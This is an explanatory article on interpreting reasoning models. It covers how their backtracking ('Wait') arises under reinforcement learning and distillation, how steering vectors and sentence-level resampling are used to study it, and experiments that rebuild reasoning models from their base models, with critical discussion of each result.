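# Interpreting reasoning models: thought anchors and steering vectors for backtracking

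## Reasoning models, backtracking and how they can be studied

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 introduced the approach in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download. In their traces, reasoning models do calculations, restate the problem, set out a plan, and write that they are unsure. They also often backtrack, which means they drop their current approach and try another, typically after the word "Wait". In 2025 a small group of researchers began studying which of these steps change the answer and what inside the model produces them.

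Much of the work came out of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy were the main supervisors. Constantin Venhoff, a MATS fellow, and Iván Arcuschin led the first paper, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), on directions inside a model that make it backtrack more or less often. (Some of the papers call reasoning models "thinking models".) The full version covers 500 tasks and three models, up from 300 tasks and two models in an early version presented at an ICLR 2025 workshop. In June 2025 two more fellows, Paul Bogdan and Uzay Macar, published *Thought Anchors* with Nanda and Conmy, on finding the sentences that most influence the rest of a reasoning trace. In July, Ward, Lin and colleagues traced part of one model's backtracking to a direction already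 present before its reasoning training, in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025). *Thought Branches* (2025) extended the *Thought Anchors* method in October. Venhoff and Arcuschin again shared first authorship of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2026), in which they and their colleagues tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models.

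### Two ways to make a reasoning model

To build a reasoning model, developers start from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. They can then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a base model trained with reinforcement learning alone. The training rewarded correct final answers and the right layout, regardless of what the reasoning contained.

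For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. The training rule scores each attempt against its group:

A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and count only the reward for correctness (1 or 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then pushes the model towards whatever the right attempts contained. If all 16 fail, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore works on behaviour that the model already produces at least sometimes, although rare behaviour can become common over thousands of steps.

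That seems to have happened with backtracking. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew much longer. The frequency of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues present this as an "aha moment". But they also doubled the maximum length of an attempt at about step 8,200, and the traces jumped in length at that point, so the extra room may explain some of the spike.

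It is also unclear how much of this was new to the model. Guo and colleagues report that the base model's training data included a significant volume of reasoning traces, and that some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, they trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1. It reached 22.3% on the same competition, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version, so exposure to o1-style traces cannot fully explain the improvement.

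Distillation is the cheaper route. A smaller model trains on text that a stronger reasoning model has written, and learns to predict it token by token. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 samples, some 600,000 of them reasoning samples filtered for correct answers, and used them to fine-tune six Qwen and Llama models with no reinforcement learning stage. The results were strong. The distilled Qwen-32B scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while the same base model after large-scale reinforcement learning of its own scored 47.0%. (DeepSeek-R1 itself mixes the two methods, with rounds of fine-tuning and rounds of reinforcement learning.)

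How a model was trained matters for explaining its backtracking. A distilled model may write "Wait" at a certain point because its teacher tended to, whether or not the word helps the smaller model. In a model trained by reinforcement learning, the habit grew while training favoured attempts that ended in correct answers. That is some evidence that the habit is useful, though a harmless habit could have grown alongside a useful one. The 2025 experiments relied heavily on distilled models, and Venhoff and colleagues left open whether their findings would apply to models trained by reinforcement learning. The 2026 paper addressed this question with four distilled models, four trained by reinforcement learning and one mixed model.

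### Thousands of tokens, each one an input to the next

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, it converts every token so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the distilled Qwen-14B model that recurs in these papers. The running list for each token is called the residual stream. Each component in a layer takes the stream as input and adds its result to it. McCormick (2025) compares this to the stations on an assembly line. The numbers at a given layer and token are called activations (there are 1,536 of them in a small model such as Qwen2.5-1.5B). Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. Each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and brings information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. After the last layer, the model computes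 a probability for every possible next token. This whole process is called a forward pass.

Researchers often need to say how far one set of probabilities is from another, and for this they use the KL divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If a model splits evenly between two answers under P and favours one of them nine to one under Q, the divergence is about 0.51 with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.37, so the order matters. In the steering work, the distributions are over the next token, before and after a change to the activations. In the resampling work, they are mostly over final answers.

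Most tools of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes internally, explain a single forward pass. They suit a question such as how a model completes "The capital of France is", but not a reasoning trace, partly because traces are so long. Bogdan and colleagues collected 20 traces from the distilled Qwen-14B on ten hard mathematics problems, and these averaged 4,208 tokens, with a separate forward pass for each token.

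After each pass, the software draws the next token at random according to the computed probabilities, so running the same prompt again gives a different trace. Bogdan and Macar point out in a post about their work that the network is deterministic but the reasoning model is not. Each trace is only one sample, so an explanation of it may describe something that happened by chance.

Each sampled token also becomes part of the input to all later forward passes. An early decision to convert a number to decimal can therefore determine the answer through its effect on the hundred sentences that follow. The pass that outputs the answer may do little more than copy a figure from a few lines above, so even a complete explanation of that pass would miss the early decision.

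The group responded by using the sentence as the unit of analysis. There are 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens, and Bogdan and Macar argue that a sentence often expresses a single proposition, while a token is only a fragment of one. Paragraphs are fewer still, but they tend to combine several steps. The 2026 paper also uses sentences, averaging the activations over each one. This doesn't prove that models compute in sentences, and Bogdan and Macar call the choice a reasonable starting point. Venhoff and colleagues instruct labellers to split any sentence that does two things at once.

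### Counting behaviours

Before intervening on any model, Venhoff and colleagues examined 100 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from OpenAI, and defined six kinds of behaviour. They then used GPT-4o to label these behaviours at scale. Their worked example is a riddle about a map, which has cities without houses, forests without trees and rivers without water.

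| Label | What the text does | Example from the riddle |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | Restates the task, gives first thoughts | "Okay, so I came across this riddle." |
| Deduction | Draws a conclusion from the current approach | "A map fits this description" |
| Adding knowledge | Brings in a recalled fact | "Rivers are defined by flowing water." |
| Example testing | Tries out a case against the current idea | "Maybe it's a dry riverbed" |
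| Uncertainty estimation | States doubt | "That might be a stretch, though." |
| Backtracking | Changes the approach | "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities" |

The team next compared five of DeepSeek's distilled models with five ordinary models, mostly instruction-tuned versions from the same Qwen and Llama families, on 100 tasks ranging from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. The distilled models wrote 27.6 sentences on average and the ordinary ones 14.4. Initialization and deduction made up similar shares of the sentences in both groups. The distilled models had clearly larger shares of backtracking and uncertainty estimation, a somewhat larger share of example testing, and a smaller share of adding knowledge. Because these are shares of all sentences, longer text alone does not explain the extra backtracking.

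The direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact figures. The paper's experimental set-up limits each response to 1,000 tokens, about a quarter of the average trace in *Thought Anchors*. If that limit applied here, the count of 27.6 covers mainly the openings of traces, and the true gap in length is wider. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes missed a behaviour or labelled one that was not there. The labelled version of the riddle response also contains sentences that do not appear in the response printed above it, including the only one labelled as uncertainty. The printed response may be abridged, or the labeller may have rewritten the text.

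More important, counting sentences doesn't show what they do, because the labels describe only their wording. The labels show that reasoning models write "Wait, perhaps" more often, which is equally consistent with backtracking being a way to rescue wrong answers, a habit of style, or a symptom of being stuck.

Some evidence supports reading backtracking as a symptom of errors. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, repeatedly sampled traces from a reasoning model until they got one under a set length, and found that accuracy fell as they raised the limit. In one problem they inspected, the model went directly to the right approach under the tighter limit but backtracked a lot under the looser one. They guessed that short traces tend to be those that were on the right track from the start. The errors in longer traces may well have caused the backtracking, so merely counting "Wait"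 across such traces could mislead someone into concluding that backtracking causes errors.

### Inserting "Wait"

The solution is to change something and watch what happens, and *s1* became known for a very simple version of this. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces written by a Google model, which is another example of distillation, on a tiny scale. Whenever the model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, they could replace it with the word "Wait" to make the model continue. In their illustration, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After "Wait" is inserted, it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

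On AIME 2024, the method raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. Accuracy leveled off after about six insertions, and too many could make the model repeat itself in loops.

Another test compared different strings, suppressing the marker twice each time, to see whether the word mattered or only the extra length. With no added word, accuracy stayed at 50.0% on AIME and fell slightly on two other benchmarks. "Hmm" and "Alternatively" also left AIME at 50.0%, while "Wait" raised it to 53.3%, a difference of one problem. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, all three words gave 59.6%. Adding a prompt to continue seems to be better than adding nothing, but these results provide very little evidence that "Wait" is special.

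The result dates from early 2025, and later tests have been less favorable. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that appending "Wait" could raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. On most problems the answer barely changed and the models often repeated themselves, while on some they alternated between answers. *Budget Internalization* (November 2026) reported a similar test on Qwen3.5-4B after training with a budget of about 4,000 tokens. The added word made the model use more tokens but did not restore the usual gain in accuracy from longer reasoning.

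## Experiments that steer backtracking and uncertainty

Unlike inserting "Wait", steering changes the model's activations without editing its text. While the model generates text, the researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the residual stream at one layer. If adding the vector makes the model backtrack more and subtracting it makes the model backtrack less, the vector's direction can drive backtracking.

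### Computing a steering vector

Venhoff and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, including spatial reasoning, probability and creative problem solving. Distilled versions of Llama-8B, Qwen-14B and Qwen-1.5B generated the reasoning traces, always picking the most probable next token, and GPT-4o labelled the six behaviours in the traces. The team built steering vectors for backtracking, uncertainty estimation, example testing and adding knowledge. They left out initialization, which happens once at the start, and deduction, which every language model does.

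Their method, difference of means, subtracts one average from another. For a given behaviour and layer:

u = (mean activation on passages with the behaviour) − (mean activation over the whole dataset)

Each passage contributes the token just before it and up to ten tokens within it. The preceding token matters because the model predicts the passage's first word at that position.

Including the backtracking passages in the dataset mean makes little difference to the steering vector. Suppose a share p of all tokens belongs to backtracking, and every token counts equally. The overall mean is then p times the backtracking mean plus (1 − p) times the mean of the rest. Subtracting it from the backtracking mean leaves (1 − p) times the difference between the backtracking mean and the mean of the rest, a vector in the same direction that is only slightly shorter.

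The team then rescales each vector to the length of the overall mean activation. For example, if activations had only two numbers, and backtracking tokens averaged (3, 1) while all tokens averaged (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0). The overall mean has length √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, so the final vector would be (1.41, 0). Adding it to an activation of (1, 2) gives (2.41, 2), and subtracting it gives (−0.41, 2). The activation's second number doesn't change because the two averages have the same second number.

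Rescaling makes the vectors comparable across behaviours but discards the size of the original difference, so a behaviour that barely shifts the activations is steered as strongly as one that shifts them a lot.

### Choosing the layer

This gives one candidate vector per layer, and the team needed to know where to steer. The direct test is activation patching: change an activation, run the rest of the model, and measure how the output moves. But that takes a forward pass for every change. Attribution patching estimates the answer from a slope instead:

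estimated effect = u · ∂L/∂a

Here L is a measure of the output and a is the activation. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. A single backward pass, the calculation developers use to train networks, gives the slopes for all activations at once. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda estimated that this reduces the computation needed to test every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL by a factor of about 30,000.

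The estimate is a linear approximation, so it is accurate only for small changes. Nanda found it decent for the output of a single attention head but bad for the whole residual stream, where Venhoff and colleagues applied it. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) wrote the error as ½ δᵀHδ plus a remainder, where δ is the change to the activation and H describes how the slope changes. Doubling δ doubles the estimate but quadruples the first term of the error. The vectors here were as long as the average activation, so the error could be large.

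L is also puzzling. Venhoff and colleagues describe their scores in terms of the KL divergence of the next-token prediction, which most naturally means the divergence between the predictions with and without the vector. That divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so the starting point is a minimum, where the slope is zero in every direction. For example, if an even split between two tokens shifts to 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε, the divergence is about 2ε², which is flat at ε = 0. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) avoided KL divergence for this reason in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

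With that choice of L, every layer would score zero, but the published scores for Llama-8B reach about 5. The team must have differentiated another quantity or measured the divergence differently. The scores are best treated as a rough ranking of layers.

Layers near the middle of each network tended to rank highest. The team steered Llama-8B at layer 12 for all four behaviours, Qwen-1.5B at layers 15 to 18, and Qwen-14B at layer 29 (24 for adding knowledge). The team avoided Llama's earliest layers, where the vectors closely resembled the representations of particular tokens. Ward and colleagues later provided a more direct check by steering the same distilled Llama with backtracking vectors from each of its 32 layers. The effect was strongest around layer 10, close to the layer that attribution patching had picked.

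### What steering changed

Venhoff and colleagues tested the vectors on 50 new tasks. In all three models, adding a vector made the corresponding behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour less common. The effect sizes are hard to determine because the results appear in a bar chart, with no numbers in the text. The chart is also inconsistent about what it measures, since its axis refers to a share of sentences and its caption to a share of tokens.

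In one published example, Qwen-14B had to find the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. Without steering, it recalled a few facts and then calculated that there are 22,100 possible hands. With the "adding knowledge" vector, it spent much longer on background, including the four suits, the 13 cards in each, and the formula for combinations.

Cosine similarity can help show how separate these behaviours are inside the model. It is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Most pairs of vectors had low similarity, but backtracking and uncertainty estimation overlapped moderately. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that models often voice doubt before they change course, but argue that the two mechanisms are still distinct. The evidence that they are distinct is fairly thin. Because these vectors overlap, adding one also adds some of the other,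 and the chart shows only how each vector affects its own behaviour.

The experiment also counted behaviours rather than correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the extra backtracking helped. Later studies did measure accuracy. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) breaks down what reasoning training changed in a model into many separate features. Removing the features that promote hesitation words cut "wait" from 5.5 to 1.5 per 1,000 tokens, and also removing a second group, called template features, cut it to 0.5. With both groups removed, responses were shorter and accuracy held up on three of four benchmarks.

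*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that steering a model towards confidence just after it proposed an answer suppressed backtracking and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The model recovered from wrong answers slightly less often, but kept right ones as often as before or slightly more often. Steering away from confidence slightly improved recovery. So backtracking seems to correct some wrong answers, but a lot of it is unnecessary.

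### A backtracking vector from the base model

Most of the tokens that Venhoff and colleagues averaged over lie inside the backtracking passage, so their vector may partly represent the word "Wait" itself. Ward and colleagues dealt with this by using earlier tokens. They collected traces from the distilled Llama-8B on 300 prompts, had GPT-4o mark the backtracking sentences, and averaged activations over a few tokens before each one. A language model processes text from left to right, so a later "Wait" can't affect these activations.

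The experiments used vectors from layer 10 of the distilled model, with windows at several distances and several steering strengths. The table gives the percentage of output words that were "wait" or "hmm" for some of the strengths tested.

| Strength | 20 tokens before | 16 before | 12 before | 8 before | 4 before | At the backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
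| 4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 7.9 | 11.0 | 14.8 | 12.0 | 8.1 | 10.8 |
| 12 | 12.0 | 27.7 | 52.4 | 31.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| 15 | 18.9 | 13.5 | 19.4 | 32.7 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

The best vectors came from about 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking, which usually covers the start of the previous sentence. At strength 12, the vector from 12 tokens earlier had five times the effect of the vector from the backtracking itself. This suggests the model carries some relevant signal well before it writes "Wait".

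At the peak of 52.4%, just over half the words were "wait" or "hmm", which doesn't indicate better reasoning. In one heavily steered trace, the model was asked to find the largest prime factor of 1011. It writes that 1011 is divisible by 3, but then keeps repeating that 1011 is not prime instead of continuing the solution.

The researchers also ran the same traces through Llama-3.1-8B, the base model from which DeepSeek made the distilled one, and computed a vector from its activations. More surprisingly, adding this vector to the distilled model induced backtracking about as well as the distilled model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model produce a single "wait" or "hmm" at any strength they tried.

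The two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, an angle of roughly 42 degrees. This is a strong match, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama-8B's residual stream, would almost always be close to perpendicular. Some similarity is expected, since both vectors come from the same text and the distilled model started out as a copy of the base model.

Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already tracks some concept relevant to backtracking, and that reasoning training repurposed it as a trigger. They don't know what the concept is. In a post about the work, Ward, Lin and colleagues say they investigated whether it might be something like uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive.

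The complete absence of backtracking in the base model depends on the measure. A count of "wait" and "hmm" would miss other responses to the vector, such as sentences that start with "However". The experiment shows that the vector doesn't make the base model write like a reasoning model, but it is weaker evidence on whether the base model uses the same concept for something similar.

Any disturbance, not just the backtracking vector, might make the distilled model backtrack, so Ward and colleagues tried five other interventions: adding the mean activation, adding random Gaussian noise, scaling up the existing activations, and adding the vectors for deduction and for initialization. The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than any of these. But noise also raised the share of "Wait", and the output seemed to the researchers to stay coherent. Perhaps the distilled model has learned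 to write "Wait" whenever its activations are unusual, and the vector is particularly effective at making them unusual. The team left this question for future work.

### Testing for a direct boost to "Wait"

A steering vector could also work trivially, by raising only the probability of the word "Wait". To score each next token, a model multiplies the final residual stream by its unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. The logit lens applies this matrix early, to an activation or a vector from a middle layer. The result shows which tokens the vector would favour if it passed straight to the output.

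In the two-number example, the steering vector was (1.41, 0). If the row for "Wait" is (1, 0), the vector directly raises the score of "Wait" by 1.41. If the row is (0, 1), the vector adds nothing directly, so it can affect that score only through the later layers.

Ward and colleagues averaged these scores over all tokens containing "wait" or "but". Their layer-10 vector from the base model had no significant positive score. Vectors from later layers boosted the words directly but were worse at inducing backtracking.

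For comparison, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve reasoning, and the one in the last layer does work by boosting particular words. It acts mostly on the first token of the response, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely.

However, the logit lens measures only the vector's direct effect on the output. More than 20 layers come after layer 10, and they may turn the vector into "Wait" in a fairly simple way. Ward and colleagues describe the vector as capturing a more abstract concept, but the test result is also consistent with something as narrow as "a correction is due soon".

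### A cause that makes a poor detector

Ward and colleagues compared the keyword count, a rough measure of backtracking, with GPT-4o's labels. Without steering, GPT-4o labelled 63% of the sentences with the keyword as backtracking, and the keyword appeared in 65% of all the sentences that GPT-4o gave that label. At strength 12, where the grid peaks, the 63% fell to 48%. The researchers themselves judged about 83% of the keyword cases to be backtracking, and they found that GPT-4o sometimes labelled real backtracking as uncertainty. The count is therefore good enough to show that steering has a large effect, but its percentages shouldn't be taken as rates of backtracking.

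A bigger limitation is that the direction did not reliably detect upcoming backtracking. The team measured how strongly each token's activation pointed along the base model's vector in ordinary traces from the distilled model. The direction was active across much of the text, whereas a trigger for backtracking should be inactive most of the time and rise sharply shortly before "Wait". Sometimes the direction was active and no backtracking followed, and sometimes the model backtracked when the direction was inactive.

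A direction can cause a behaviour without being a reliable sign of it. Suppose a model backtracks whenever x + y is greater than 4, where x is the activation along the steering direction and y is everything else that contributes. In ordinary text, x varies between 0 and 2. The model doesn't backtrack when x is 2 and y is 1, but it does when x is 0 and y is 5, so predicting backtracking from x alone would fail in both cases. Yet adding 5 to x makes the model backtrack every time, as long as y isn't negative.

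Difference of means can still find such a direction. If x is slightly higher on average before backtracking, averaging over many passages will reveal the difference, even when x is a poor predictor of backtracking in any single passage. The example also fits the team's observation that steering works at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Ward and colleagues suspect that their direction is one of several signals that the model combines. Steering pushes that signal far enough to trigger backtracking by itself, which may rarely happen in normal use.

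*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) also linked "wait" to several internal features. It studied the same pair of Llama models with crosscoders, auxiliary networks that learn a shared set of features for both, and found a small set of features that are active before "wait" and make the word more or less likely. Changing these features led to different kinds of reasoning, including starting again from the beginning, recalling earlier knowledge, expressing uncertainty and double-checking.

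The features in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* also have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. In a version of the model that almost never hesitated, adding the template features alone raised the rate of "wait" by 0.2 per 1,000 tokens, adding the hesitation features alone raised it by 1.5, and adding both raised it by 8.2.

Conversely, a direction can be good for detecting a property but useless for steering it. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) used an arithmetic task in which the model searches for a solution and can backtrack. A linear readout of the activations could detect whether the reasoning was correct, but steering along the corresponding directions brought no consistent improvement. This is likely because the activations reflect whether the model has found the right steps, and adding a "correct" signal doesn't supply those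 steps.

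## Experiments that rebuild a reasoning model from its base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues tried to find out whether reasoning training has to teach a base model how to check a result or change its approach, or only when to do so. A base model that can already do both might still fail at hard problems because it rarely does them at the right moment.

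Model diffing means comparing a model with a further-trained version of itself to see what the training changed. Venhoff and colleagues call their variant constructive model diffing, because they add interpretable parts to the base model and measure how much of the reasoning model's advantage this recovers. The parts are vectors, each of which makes the base model perform one type of reasoning step, and a classifier that determines when to apply each vector.

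Venhoff and colleagues posted the first version in October 2025 and concluded that reasoning models in general mainly learn timing. In the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they kept the title but limited that conclusion to RL-trained models and argued that distilled models do learn new skills.

### Sorting sentences into categories

The six behaviours in the earlier steering work came from people reading traces. This time the team wanted the categories to come from the model's activations, so they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few items in a fixed list of directions:

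z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the average activation over one sentence. The matrix W_enc gives the sentence a score for each category, and TopK sets all but the k largest scores to zero (k was 3 in the October version). W_dec has one direction per category, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, weighted by the scores after TopK. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets.

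Sparse autoencoders usually have far more directions than the activation has numbers, so that each direction can stand for something specific. The ICML version of Venhoff and colleagues' paper instead uses only 5 to 15 categories, which forces the autoencoder to group sentences into broad types. For the October version, they trained autoencoders on 430,122 sentences from traces on 12,102 exam questions, and OpenAI's o4-mini then named each category from examples. The distilled Qwen-14B had five categories and the distilled Llama-8B had 15, including "Planning Next Steps", "Numeric Calculation Steps" and "Verifying Intermediate Steps" (for example, "Wait, but hold on, is that correct?").

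The categories may be less distinct than their names make them seem. In October the team reported that the autoencoders' directions were almost parallel, with cosine similarities near 1, so they judged independence by asking a language model to compare the written descriptions. This doesn't invalidate the experiment, because the autoencoder only labels sentences and the team trained the steering vectors separately.

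### Training a vector for each category

The steering vectors in the previous section were differences between averages. Here the researchers searched for each vector directly, by adjusting it until the base model found the reasoning model's sentences more probable. The quantity they minimised is:

L(v) = −Σ log p_base(next token of the sentence | text so far, with v added)

The base model's weights stay fixed, and only v changes. For each category in the October version, the team took the 8,192 highest-scoring sentences and kept the 2,048 to which the base model assigned the lowest probability, since those provide the most training signal. They also trained a general "bias vector" on randomly chosen traces to capture features that reasoning traces share, such as first-person writing.

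### Running two models side by side

In the hybrid, the base model writes the text while the reasoning model processes the same text. The autoencoder identifies the most active category from the reasoning model's activations, and the software adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. In the ICML version, the software adds the vector only where the two models predict different next tokens.

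At this last step, the October version instead tried each vector at several strengths and over several stretches of preceding text, then kept the resulting token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability.

The measure of success is the share of the gap that the hybrid recovers:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

A recovery of 0% means that the hybrid did no better than the base model, and 100% means that it matched the reasoning model. The main tests were GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH500, which has 500 competition problems. The October results were:

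| Reasoning model | Base, MATH500 | Hybrid, MATH500 | Reasoning model, MATH500 | Recovery, MATH500 | Recovery, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 17.7% | no gap to recover |
| Distilled Llama-8B | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3.5% | 56.1% |
| Distilled Qwen-14B | 58.6 | 75.4 | 86.4 | 60.4% | 64.7% |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57.1% | 81.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91% | 57.9% |

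The headline claim, "up to 91%" of the gap while steering 12% of tokens, comes from a single result in the table, for QwQ-32B (a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team) on MATH500. Some of the other percentages are shares of very small gaps. The distilled Qwen-32B beat its base model by only 2.2 points on GSM8K, so recovering 81.8% of the gap meant gaining 1.8 points. The last two rows have the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, but its MATH500 scores in those rows differ by four points.

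### From 91% to a split result

The ICML version covers nine pairs of models. Venhoff and colleagues report that hybrids recovered roughly 76% of the gap for the four RL-trained models but only 11% for distilled ones. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to coordinate mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation adds new ones.

One of the best results is for ORZ-32B, an openly released model trained by reinforcement learning directly from Qwen2.5-32B. Venhoff and colleagues raised the base model's GSM8K score from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for ORZ-32B. This closed 26.0 points of the 27.7-point gap between the two models, or about 94%.

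The 11% is slightly too high for distilled models, since the four distilled pairs average about 8.5%. The published figure appears to include QwQ-32B, which the ICML version classes as a mixture of the two training methods, and adding it brings the average to 10.7%. If each pair counts equally, QwQ-32B recovered only about 20%. In October, the team reported the 91% for this same model, which they then described as RL-trained and contrasted with distillation.

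The distilled models' results also dropped a lot between versions. In October, the distilled Qwen-14B and Qwen-32B recovered more than half of the gap on both benchmarks, and the four distilled models averaged about 35% on MATH500. Those results would not have suggested that distillation installs new skills. Such a large drop means that recovery depends heavily on how the researchers build the hybrid, not just on the models.

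The prompt may matter as much as the steering. In the October version, the team prompted the base models to explain their reasoning step by step, and Qwen2.5-32B scored 92.6% on GSM8K. In the ICML version, they used a minimal prompt, and the same model scored 69.5%. The two versions may differ in other settings too, but if the prompt explains the difference, the step-by-step prompt would have closed about 83% of the gap to ORZ-32B without any steering vectors. That would still fit the idea that the base model already had the skills, but the hybrid would be a weaker demonstration of it.

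### What the parts of the hybrid contribute

To see which components mattered, the team removed or randomised them. The October results for QwQ-32B on MATH500 were:

| Steering | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.4% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% |
| Bias vector plus random vectors | 77.2% |
| Bias vector plus trained vectors, category chosen at random | 77.8% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% |

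The bias vector alone recovered 58% of the gap. Adding random vectors, or the trained vectors in the wrong places, had almost no further effect. Adding the trained vectors with the proper category raised accuracy by another 7.6 points, about a third of the gap, and this additional gain supports the claim about timing.

Venhoff and colleagues regard the bias vector as mostly stylistic. They had o4-mini compare 500 pairs of responses, and it found that the bias vector turned terse numbered steps into fuller explanations. But those explanations also recalled relevant theorems and verified intermediate results, which is hard to call style. If a constant vector, applied without any timing, makes the model check its work, then much of the October gain had little to do with learning when to reason.

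### How much the reasoning model contributes

The biggest difficulty with the hybrid is that the full reasoning model runs the whole time. It processes every token and determines when to steer and in which direction, and the vectors are trained on its sentences. If steering always changed the base model's token to the one the reasoning model would have produced, the hybrid would reproduce the reasoning model's answer exactly, and recovery would be 100% regardless of what the base model could do by itself.

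In October, the team replied that 15 vectors can't hold enough information to produce the right tokens across hundreds of different problems. That is true of the vectors, but the reasoning model also adds information through its choice at every step. For the smaller models, the October hybrid could offer it up to 50 combinations of strength and position per token. When the team cut this to a narrower default, recovery for the distilled Qwen-14B on MATH500 fell from 60.4% to 38.8%, and the Llama-8B hybrid dropped below its own base model. The wider range also included gentler strengths, which suited the smaller models, so losing those may explain part of the drop.

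The contrast between RL-trained and distilled models is more informative than either number alone, because the reasoning model helps in the same way in both cases. But differences in writing style could explain the contrast, even if the base model already has the underlying skills in both cases. An RL-trained model learned from its own attempts, so its traces probably stay fairly close to what the base model would write, while a distilled model copies DeepSeek-R1's very different style. A handful of constant vectors may be enough to make up for a small difference in style but not a large one.

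In October, Venhoff and colleagues wrote that the poor results for the 1.5B and 8B models might reflect "less clean steering directions". In the ICML version, they interpret low recovery across the distilled models as a sign of new skills. As further evidence, they report that the category vectors reached a far lower loss for RL-trained models, meaning that the base model could learn to predict those models' sentences much better. They call the two findings independent, but both rely on the same trained vectors, and the loss could also be lower because the RL-trained models simply write more like their base models.

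The result for reinforcement learning also has limits. On harder mathematics, recovery fell to about 49% for the 7B and 32B RL-trained models. The base model may lack the skills needed to recover the rest, or these particular vectors may have failed to trigger them, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. High recovery is therefore better evidence than low recovery. It shows that a fixed base model can produce most of a successful solution with help from a few added directions, but not that it could have found the solution alone.

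### What distillation adds

Other studies give conflicting evidence on whether distilled models have anything new. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for the distilled Llama-8B's reasoning features in the base model. They trained a conventional sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features and selected the 200 most active around ten words typical of reasoning traces. They reviewed these by hand and judged that 46 represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Amplifying the best of the 46 raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of four problems out of 30.

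The researchers then trained an autoencoder on the base model reading ordinary text, and continued its training after switching the text, the model or both. They counted a feature as present if one of the autoencoder's directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. None of the 46 features were present at the start, and none appeared when the distilled model read ordinary text. When the base model read reasoning traces, 4% appeared. When the distilled model read reasoning traces, 60% or 51% appeared, depending on which of the two the researchers switched first.

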